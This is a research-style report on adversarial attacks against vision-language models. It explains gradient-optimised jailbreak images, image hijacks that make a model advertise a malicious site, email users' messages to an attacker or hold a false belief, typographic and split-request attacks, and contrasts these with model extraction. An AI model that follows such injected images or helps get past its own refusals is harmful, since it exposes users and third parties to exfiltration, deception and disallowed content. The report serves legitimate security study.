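# Evasion attacks on vision-language models through images and text, and how they differ from model extraction

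## What evasion and extraction mean, and how a model reads a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate computers from screenshots. Neither evasion nor model extraction requires breaking into the system that runs the model. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input at the time of use to make a trained model answer wrongly or otherwise behave as the attacker wants, without changing the model. In a model extraction attack, someone sends queries and uses the answers to copy the model's abilities or to recover its design or weights (the numbers set during training). Extraction usually works with correct answers.

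Evasion and extraction both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning systems. The field also includes poisoning, a separate subject, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the weights before anyone uses the model.

### Definitions

Terms vary from paper to paper, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardize them. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker tries to violate. Evasion is an integrity violation, which forces a system to misperform and produce the output the attacker wants. Model extraction is a privacy compromise, which leaks restricted or proprietary information. Another category, availability, covers attempts to keep other users from getting an answer in time.

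Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under "privacy", an odd heading because a company's model is not personal data. They acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity would say "confidentiality", and explain that researchers in this field have come to use "privacy" for both a model's secrets and people's. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), uses "confidentiality". The older term is better here because it clearly distinguishes extraction, which attacks the confidentiality of the model, from evasion, which attacks the integrity of its outputs.

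NIST uses "evasion" only for predictive AI, meaning systems that assign a label or a number. For generative AI, which includes every VLM, Vassilev and colleagues speak of direct prompting attacks, where the attacker is the user, and indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read. They also add another attacker aim, misuse enablement, for attacks that get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model's outputs. Jailbreaks, which get a model to give a response its safety training should make it refuse, fall under that aim rather than under integrity. Two doctored pictures can therefore fall into different categories even if the attacker computed both with the same algorithm, because one makes a chatbot misdescribe a street scene and the other makes it answer a forbidden question. In this report, "evasion"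 covers all of these attacks, since in each one someone crafts an input for a finished model and leaves its weights unchanged.

"Extraction" can refer to the leak of at least three different things from a deployed model. The model may leak training data, for example by repeating a memorised passage or email address when someone supplies the right beginning. It may also leak its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of such prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. "Model extraction" refers only to the third kind of leak, that of the model itself, meaning its weights, its architecture or a working imitation of its behaviour. A system prompt may be valuable, but an attacker cannot run the model from it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI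 Security in the Foundation Model Era*, make the same distinction by classifying attacks according to what they start from and what they yield. Training-data extraction goes from a model to data, model extraction goes from one model to another, and jailbreaks go from data to a model, since a crafted input changes what the model does.

### One small model, attacked both ways

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show both attacks in full. Suppose it filters spam. The input *a* measures how many suspicious words an email contains and *b* how many ordinary, reassuring ones, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter computes a score

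z = 2a − b − 0.5

and passes it through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives exactly one half. Above that, the filter calls the email spam.

An extractor who knows the form of the filter but not its two weights (2 and −1) or its constant (−0.5) can find all three numbers with three queries.

| Query (a, b) | Probability returned | Score before the sigmoid |
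|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

The attacker sees only the middle column but can invert the sigmoid to recover each score, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first query's score is the constant. Subtracting it from the second score gives the weight on *a*, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from the third gives the weight on *b*, −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The attacker now has an exact copy of the model. This kind of model is called logistic regression, and it was among the first that researchers copied from commercial online services, in 2016.

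The difficulty of extraction depends heavily on how much the service reveals. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals hardly helps the owner, because the attacker still gets weights of about 2.01 and −1.03. Returning only "spam" or "not spam" helps much more. The three queries then yield only three labels, and the attacker has to send many more to trace the line where the label changes. Even after tracing that line perfectly, the attacker could copy every decision without learning the original weights, because a filter with the score 4a − 2b − 1 would label every email as the original does.

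Suppose a spammer wants to get an email at (0.5, 0.2) past the filter. Its score is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57, so the filter blocks it. The spammer is willing to change each input by at most 0.15, so that the message still does its job. The weight on *a* is positive and the weight on *b* is negative, so the spammer lowers *a* and raises *b* to reduce the score. That gives (0.35, 0.35), with a score of 0.7 − 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 and a probability of 0.46. The email now gets through, and the filter is unchanged.

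The score moved by 0.45, which is the allowed change (0.15) times the sum of the sizes of the weights (2 + 1). Any allowed change above 0.1 would have been enough to flip the verdict. Only one of the four ways to move both inputs up or down by 0.15 flips it, and an attacker who has already made the three extraction queries knows which one.

Choosing the direction of each change gives a modest advantage with two inputs, but the advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear model has a thousand inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, and every input moves by a thousandth. If all the moves push the score the same way, it shifts by 1.0. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03. A colour photograph of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million input values. Inputs like the spammer's second email are usually called adversarial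 examples, and the linear explanation for them is that neural networks, though not linear, may behave linearly enough for many tiny coordinated changes to add up. Zhang and colleagues list this explanation beside several rivals, including blind spots that the training data never covered and a reliance on fine, high-frequency detail that people barely see. They also report objections to most of these explanations and call the cause an open question, but the attack that came out of the linear explanation works regardless.

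### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts, a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, and a picture passes through them in that order.

Software resizes the picture before the model processes it. Early models resized every image to one fixed size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how this changed in Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly available models: from Qwen2-VL onwards, the whole image is still resized, but a larger image produces more pieces. In both cases, the pixels that reach the encoder often differ from those a person sees on the screen.

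Next the software cuts the image into a grid of square patches, and the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. Many models then combine these vectors into a smaller number. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A token is the unit a language model processes; in text, it is a word or part of one. According to *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs understand long texts presented as images, Qwen3-VL's patches are 16 pixels wide, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels makes 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches. Merging reduces these to 784 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

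The projector then converts the encoder's vectors into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the final step as

p(answer | image, question) = f(answer | [Z ; emb(question)])

where Z is the list of projected patches, emb(question) is the list of word vectors for the question, the semicolon joins the two lists end to end, and f is the language model. The model reads the patches exactly as if they were words that happened to come before the question. It then produces its answer one token at a time.

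A simple projector can be enough to connect an image encoder to a language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by using a single matrix to connect the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, to an existing language model, Vicuna. They left the encoder unchanged. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures.

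Lee and colleagues tried an even leaner version of this on a far larger model. They used a projector with 50 million parameters to connect the encoder from Kimi K2.6 (about 400 million parameters) to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no native vision. They trained only the projector. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% without the images. The encoder and projector together make up less than a thousandth of the system's parameters.

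They also tested where the recognition happens. A simple statistical probe on the projector's output could already separate the object in a picture from its background, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03 to that. This suggests that most of the recognition happens in the small vision side, and the large language model translates the result into words. An attacker who can corrupt the encoder's output therefore corrupts nearly all the information the language model receives about the picture. It is unclear how far this finding applies to most current VLMs, which train the encoder and language model together, or to Qwen3-VL, which feeds visual information into several layers of its language model instead of only the first.

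Attacks repeatedly exploit three features of this pipeline. First, pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can change each one slightly and calculate the effect in advance, whereas an attacker working on text must swap one token for another from a fixed vocabulary. Second, developers reuse encoders: LLaVA borrowed CLIP's and GLM-5.2 borrowed Kimi's. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that a VLM can inherit an encoder's weaknesses along with its abilities. Third, a photographed sign, a scanned letter and the user's own question all reach the language model as vectors in one sequence, and nothing in that sequence guarantees that the model will treat only the user's words as a request. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security holes in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions,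 and compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

This last problem may get worse as models get better at reading small text, because they can presumably read an attacker's small text too. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of reading illegible text with VLMs, notes that resizing images to a fixed size used to lose fine textual detail, which models with variable resolution are supposed to keep.

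### Safety training, and what evaders want

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. It picks up many abilities this way, including some that its developer would rather not offer to everyone. The developer then trains it on example answers written by people, and usually then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this step, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

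Safety training makes a model likely to refuse the sorts of request it covered, but most of the underlying knowledge remains, so a jailbreak can still draw it out. Vassilev and colleagues describe two broad ways in which safety training fails. In the first, the attacker exploits a conflict between training goals, for instance between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. In the second, the attacker puts the request in a form that safety training never covered but the model understands, such as an unusual encoding or a rare language. Pictures are likely to be another such form, since Jain and colleagues observe that safety alignment is commonly stronger for text than for images and sound. For example, LLaVA's 158,000 visual training examples taught it to talk about pictures, so whatever tendency to refuse it had must have come mostly from the text-only model it was built on.

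Evasion attacks on VLMs pursue three aims.

In a jailbreak, the attacker, normally the user, wants a disallowed response. The model interprets the picture and the request correctly but fails to refuse. Any harm falls on the people affected by what the attacker does with the answer.

The attacker may instead want a false description. The question can be innocent, such as "what does this sign say?", and no content rule applies. The answer is wrong, perhaps in a way the attacker chose. The victim is the person or system that relies on it, such as a blind user, a content moderator or a vehicle.

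The last aim is to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker plants a command in material that the model will read on another person's behalf. The attack is more serious when the model is an agent, a system that can send messages, click buttons or run programs, because the model can then carry out the planted command.

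Jain and colleagues organise the research literature along the same lines. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 20 cover attacks on integrity, in the narrow sense of false descriptions and similar errors, 21 cover attacks on safety, 14 cover attacks on control over instructions, and 11 cover poisoning, with one study counted twice. Fifty-eight of the 65 involve images or video. Jain and colleagues warn that the aims overlap in practice, since a perturbation that makes a model misread an image may also weaken its refusals, so they file each attack under its main purpose. The aims are still worth keeping apart because a defence against one may do nothing for another. For example, a filter for harmful answers will not stop a model from calling a red light green.

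### What the attacker knows, changes and counts as success

Attackers differ in how much of the target they can see. With white-box access they can inspect the weights, as anyone can when the developer has published them. They can then calculate the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each input value. In the spam filter the gradient of the score is (2, −1), so the spammer lowered the first input and raised the second. In a VLM the same calculation runs backwards from a desired answer through the language model, the projector and the encoder to every pixel. With black-box access attackers see only the model's answers. They can probe by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to fool ordinary classifiers. Or they can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect,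 and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Gray-box access lies in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

White-box attacks assume a great deal about the attacker's knowledge and access, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box results are better evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product today. Of the 65 studies Jain and colleagues tallied, 36 make black-box assumptions, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mix. These counts depend on definitions, however. Zhang and colleagues call an attack gray-box if it learns anything from querying the target and reserve "black-box" for attacks that rely on transfer alone, while NIST counts both as black-box. Checking what the attacker knew and could access is therefore safer than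 relying on the label.

The second question is how much the attacker changed the input. A perturbation budget sets the limit. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, the usual condition is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget and the bars denote a measure of size. Under the most common measure, the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change. With brightness values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, which is hard to see in a busy photograph. The spammer's 0.15 per input was a budget of this type. Another measure limits how many pixels change but lets each of those change by any amount, which suits a sticker or a patch.

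The attacker searches for the best δ within the budget. Jain and colleagues write each version of the attack as an optimisation problem. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ that moves the output as far as possible from the correct one, while in a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ that brings it as close as possible to a chosen output. For a jailbreak, the attacker maximises the probability that the answer contains the forbidden content.

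Lee and colleagues tested a related model, GLM-5.3, on pictures with random noise and altered brightness and saturation, and found no clear overall loss of accuracy at moderate levels. Accuracy fell by 17 to 21 points only under extreme changes, such as multiplying the brightness by twelve. An adversarial perturbation can do harm while staying small because every part of it is computed to push the model in the direction the attacker wants.

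Many attacks on VLMs have no budget, though. Someone who writes a sentence into a picture isn't trying to keep the pixels close to an original, and an attacker who is also the user has nobody to hide the changes from. A small budget matters when a person will look at the picture and might become suspicious, or when researchers want to show how small a change can fool the model.

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful or the share of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts. If an attack works on 20% of attempts and the attacker makes ten independent attempts at each request, it will succeed on about 89% of requests. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a crude check that the response lacks phrases like "I can't help with that", which will count a page of nonsense as a success. The rate also means little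 without the figure for the same requests with no attack, since some models answer a fair share of those anyway. An attack with a 90% success rate in one paper may well be weaker than an attack with a 40% rate in another. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods.

### Evasion before 2023

The oldest work that Vassilev and colleagues cite under evasion dates from 1988, but the first attackers with something to gain were spammers. In January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that one learning spam filter could be used to find words that would get an email past another filter. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could beat linear classifiers, such as the two-input filter above, by inserting "good words". Inserting good words raises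 *b*, which is half of the move from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.35, 0.35).

In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to compute changes that fooled more complicated models, which many researchers had hoped would be harder to fool. Szegedy's group worked on deep neural networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for altered pictures that look the same to a person but get a different label from the network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the computation to a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction most increases the network's error. The spammer's move is this method in two dimensions. Projected gradient descent, which became a standard tool, takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the budget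 after each one. Other researchers found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a network misclassify most images they are added to. These patterns also carried over between networks of different design.

Researchers soon carried out evasion attacks with physical objects. They printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. Actual offenders seem to have used simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. They also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial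 ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The academic literature of those years mostly covers gradient-based attacks, so it is a poor guide to what criminals were doing.

Defences did not keep up with attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. The most useful surviving defence was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

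In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found a much simpler attack on CLIP, a model whose training on pictures and captions from the internet had also taught it to read. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. It required only a pen and paper, with no gradient or access to the model's weights. LLaVA adopted CLIP's image encoder two years later.

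## Images optimised to break refusals (2023)

In 2023, open VLMs such as LLaVA gave researchers a new kind of target, chatbots with image input, some safety training and public weights. Between May and September, several groups applied the previous decade's gradient methods to these models and computed images that made them answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Automated text attacks had mostly failed until then, for a reason that explains much of why images worked.

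### Why text was hard

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, started with text alone. They used two automatic methods, each to search for 30 tokens that would make a chat model produce a particular toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, which had learned to avoid such language, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time.

That could mean Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues used brute force on GPT-2, a small older model, to collect problems with known solutions. In each problem, some short string of tokens would make the model produce an unlikely next word. The better attack solved 11% of these problems, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The 8% was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

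The text attacks struggled because they could only swap one token for another. A gradient shows which small change to a token's vector would make the toxic phrase more likely, but usually no real token has the resulting vector, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of switching to one that exists. Pixel values can be changed by small amounts, so an attacker can apply the gradient's change to an image directly.

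An attacker also has far more possible images to choose from than texts of the same token length. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated the difference for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM that, despite its name, uses Vicuna as its language model. MiniGPT-4 turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, but only 10^128 ways to fill 32 places from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of images, because the encoder will give many of them almost the same vectors.

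### Projected gradient descent on a VLM

The attacker first needs a number that measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. Suppose *x* is the picture, *q* the question, and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ the tokens the attacker wants the model to produce. The usual measure, called the loss, is

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x, q) + log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, q, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

Each term is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier tokens, so a single pass through the model gives the whole sum. If three wanted tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of producing all three is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2. If the attacker raises each probability to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32.

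Projected gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The attacker uses the gradient ∇L to move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at 120 and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 112 and 128. A step of 2 from 127 would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128.

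In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the update with a plus sign because their attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label. They also tested whether the method gets stuck in poor local maxima by running it on each of several images from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation budget. The final losses for each image were similar, so the starting point made little difference to the attack, at least against the small image classifiers they tested.

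Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text usually continues without further help. Attackers therefore tend to optimise the image to produce only the opening of the harmful answer, such as a toxic phrase or an agreement to help.

### Aiming at the answer or at the encoder

Raising the probability of chosen words requires gradients through the whole system. An attacker can also ignore the answer and work on the encoder alone, looking for a picture within the budget whose encoded vector is as close as possible to that of a chosen target:

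minimise ‖E(x) − E(target)‖

Here E is the encoder. If E maps two pictures to almost identical vectors, the language model cannot distinguish them, however different they look to a person.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes two targets for an attacker who wants a chosen response to a picture. The attacker can match the picture's vector to that of the response's text or to that of an image generated from the text. For jailbreaks, image targets worked far better than text targets. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) paired a vague, harmless question with a harmless-looking picture whose vector matched that of a forbidden subject. The language model took the subject from the picture and answered. They sent 6,400 queries to LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open VLM, and three people who did not see the inputs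 judged the answers. With the best images as targets, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. With text as the target, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model.

Shayegani and colleagues attribute the near-zero rate to the "modality gap", the separation between CLIP's vectors for texts and its vectors for pictures. They suspect that a picture pushed towards a text's vector ends up far from where real pictures lie, so the language model cannot interpret it. The rate also serves as a control, since it suggests that the vague questions alone produced almost nothing harmful.

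Matching vectors needs much less access to the model, because developers often reuse public encoders. It also gives the attacker less control than optimising the output, which lets the attacker choose the model's words. Matching vectors only changes what the model takes the picture to show, and the intended answer may not follow.

### The first results

After their text attacks failed, Carlini and colleagues tried image attacks on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent until the model began its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The user's messages were harmless. The attack succeeded in every case on all four models.

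An answer counted towards the 100% if it contained the toxic phrase anywhere, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. In the text experiments, the same rule counted a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking. The experiment therefore shows that an image can control a model's words, which is different from getting useful help with something harmful. Carlini and colleagues give only a few examples of such help. In one, the model answered a question about getting away with murder that it normally declined. The advice was poor, probably because the model was not capable of better.

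They also set no tight limit on how much the pixels could change, since they wanted to know whether any picture would work. Afterwards, they measured the change to each image as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and found it small. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average change was 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the rest, a difference of about three to five times.

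### One picture for many requests

Qi and colleagues wanted a universal adversarial image. For a VLM, this means one image that works with many questions, rather than one pattern that works on many photographs.

They built their picture from only 66 insulting sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, optimising it to make the model more likely to produce those sentences. The optimisation included no question. They then gave MiniGPT-4 the picture together with 40 harmful requests of four kinds, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, with budgets out of 255.

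| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Budget of 16 | No budget | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crimes, yet the picture made MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce both. Its identity attacks also targeted groups that the sentences never mentioned. Qi and colleagues explain this by analogy with prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a frozen model to a task by optimising vectors placed in front of its input. A few examples are often enough to teach a model the general task this way. On this view, the 66 sentences were examples of what an unrestrained model would write, and the picture moved MiniGPT-4 towards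 behaving like one. The explanation fits the results, but Qi and colleagues did not examine the model's internals to confirm it.

MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to half the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture. The attack added about 34 percentage points, so the 84% figure alone exaggerates its effect. The effect also looks smaller in a larger test with automatic judges. Across 1,000 other harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9.4% of answers with an ordinary picture and at most 24.7% with an adversarial one. The two tests are hard to compare because they used different prompts and, as Qi and colleagues point out, such filters miss a lot. Still, the attack's universality seems better established than any particular figure for its strength.

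Optimising text instead of images to break refusals took about twelve times as much computation and was mostly less effective. For violence and crime, it did worse than no attack, perhaps because the meaningless tokens disrupted the model's responses. Qi and colleagues warned that better text methods might narrow the gap.

### Controlling more than refusals

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) treated jailbreaking as one case of a more general attack. An attacker can define any behaviour by specifying the output they want for each possible user message, then optimise a single image to make the model behave that way. They summed the loss over many user messages so that the image would also work with messages not used in the optimisation. Their target was a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a Meta model with fairly thorough safety training for its time.

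The researchers optimised images to produce four behaviours. One image made the model answer every message with the same sentence advertising a malicious website. Another made it write a correctly formatted command to email the user's message to the attacker. A third jailbroke the model, and a fourth made it respond as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

Example answers would have been a poor target for the false belief, because most questions have the same answer wherever the Eiffel Tower is. Bailey and colleagues instead typed the false claim into the model as text, recorded the probabilities it gave to every possible next token, and optimised the picture to reproduce them. They justified this with a finding from distillation (training one model on another's outputs) that full probabilities carry much more information than the final answer. This is also why the spam filter was so easy to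 copy when it returned probabilities.

The percentages of successes were as follows.

| Attack | Fixed sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Picture, budget of 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Picture, budget of 4 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Picture, budget of 8 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| Picture, budget of 32 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Picture, no budget | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
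| Optimised text | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | not tried |

The test for the fixed sentence was strict, since the whole reply had to match exactly on 1,000 unseen messages. The evidence for the false belief is much thinner because it rests on 20 questions, although some successes went beyond repeating the claim. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. Bailey and colleagues state that all four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time and that they need only small changes to the picture. The two claims do not hold together for the false belief, because with a budget of 8 that attack worked on one question in 20.

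They also tested an attacker who controls only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement on a web page. A patch that always sat in the same place and covered 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time. When its position varied, the patch had to cover about half the picture to do as well.

### How much follows from this

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would break text-only models too, rather than concluding that adding vision had broken models that were safe with text. Within weeks, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this. Its method used the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps at every position, then ran the model on a sample of them and kept the best. A single suffix found this way made Vicuna comply with 98% of unseen harmful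 requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 84%.

An older text method also reached 98% on Vicuna when Zou and colleagues gave it the same goal. The 8% that Carlini and colleagues measured was therefore probably due partly to their harder goal, a specific toxic phrase, and partly to weak search methods. Zou and colleagues' method also produced the optimised text in the table above, which achieved 82% on jailbreaks compared with 92% for the best picture, a difference of ten answers out of 100 test requests. Pictures had a much clearer lead on tasks that required exact control, such as the fixed sentence and the email command. *Align is not Enough* (2025) describes an attack that combines a universal picture with a universal suffix.

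Converting pictures into discrete tokens, instead of processing them as continuous values, did little to protect the Chameleon family of models from optimised images. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked these models in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. The conversion blocks the gradient, which prevents the simplest attack, so they replaced it during the attack with a continuous approximation. The resulting pictures drew harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They also beat text optimised for the same goal, with a third of the computation.

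A more serious objection is that the models' safety training was weak. A model that answers half of all requests about violent crime has little protection to begin with, and even the models that refused more often had learned to do so mainly from text. Bailey and colleagues suspect that training LLaVA to process images had undone some of Llama 2's safety training. But weak safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because their version of LLaVA complied with only 4% of harmful requests before the attack and 92% after it. Qi and colleagues found something similar with their own version built on Llama 2, which left the language model unchanged. On a benchmark of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic answers rose from 9% to 52%.

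Newer open models were also vulnerable. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, attacked Phi-3.5-Vision, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL, which gave unsafe answers to only 2% to 3% of harmful requests without an attack. With one universal image for each model, the rates rose to 93%, 65% and 73% respectively. However, all three models are small compared with commercial ones.

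Their experiment also exposed a weakness in the usual goal of optimising for one fixed opening. A picture optimised for "Sure, here it is" worked on only 21% of requests to Phi-3.5, compared with 93% when they varied the opening during optimisation. An attacker who optimises for agreement may get a model that agrees and then says nothing useful. Bailey and colleagues offer this as the reason their jailbreak did worse with no limit on changes to the picture than with a tight one. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the pictures with the lowest loss do not always succeed. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker optimised for the wrong thing. *JaiLIP* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent is still widely used for jailbreak pictures, and that success still depends largely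 on how much the attacker changes the picture.

The 2023 experiments showed that images can override the safety training of several open models, sometimes with changes a person would hardly notice, and that a single image can do this for requests that were not used to optimise it. They are much weaker evidence of practical danger, because almost all of them assumed an attacker who has the model's weights. Such an attacker can often use a simpler method, such as retraining the model to stop refusing or writing the start of its reply. When Rahmatullaev and colleagues began the reply with "Sure, here it is" and used no adversarial image, this worked better on two of their four models than the image they had optimised for that phrase. A jailbreak image is more useful against someone else's copy of an open model, where it has to keep working after the image is processed. Rahmatullaev and colleagues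 found that even rounding the pixel values to save the file could break an attack, until they made it more robust by adding random noise during optimisation.

Attacks on models with secret weights depend on transfer from other models, and early results were mixed. A picture that Qi and colleagues made for MiniGPT-4 raised toxic answers from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna. On the Llama 2 version of LLaVA, their best picture from MiniGPT-4 raised toxic answers from 9% to 18%, and the one made with no limit on the perturbation left the model slightly less toxic than before. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence attack did not transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another open VLM, in either direction. They then optimised one picture on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, which succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those two and never on BLIP-2. The picture did lower the loss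 on BLIP-2 from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so it moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough. Bailey and colleagues thought that optimising on more models at once might make the attack transfer.

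## Requests written into pictures or divided between picture and text (2023 to 2025)

An attacker who can't compute gradients through a model can still change the form of a request. People did this to ChatGPT from its first release by rewording their text. From late 2023, researchers did the same with pictures, typing forbidden words into an image or dividing a request so that neither the picture nor the message looked harmful on its own. Most of these attacks need only ordinary access to a chatbot, so they were a more practical threat than the optimised images of 2023. The success rates below come from models of 2023 and 2024, and the same methods are less effective against many newer ones.

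### Crafted text, and two explanations of why it works

A VLM contains a language model, so it is vulnerable to the attacks that work on language models. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several types of these attacks. Some attackers put the request inside a role or a story, sometimes a story within a story. Others disguise the sensitive words with misspellings, synonyms or a cipher that the model can decode, or split the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to join. Zou and colleagues' optimised suffixes serve the same purpose with strings of tokens that mostly look like nonsense. One attack replaces a sensitive word with a drawing of its letters made from keyboard characters, which is close to putting the word in a picture.

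Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that such different tricks work because of two failures of safety training, which NIST's taxonomy also lists.

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the conflict between a model's training goals, which include continuing text plausibly and following instructions. For example, if an attacker gets the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

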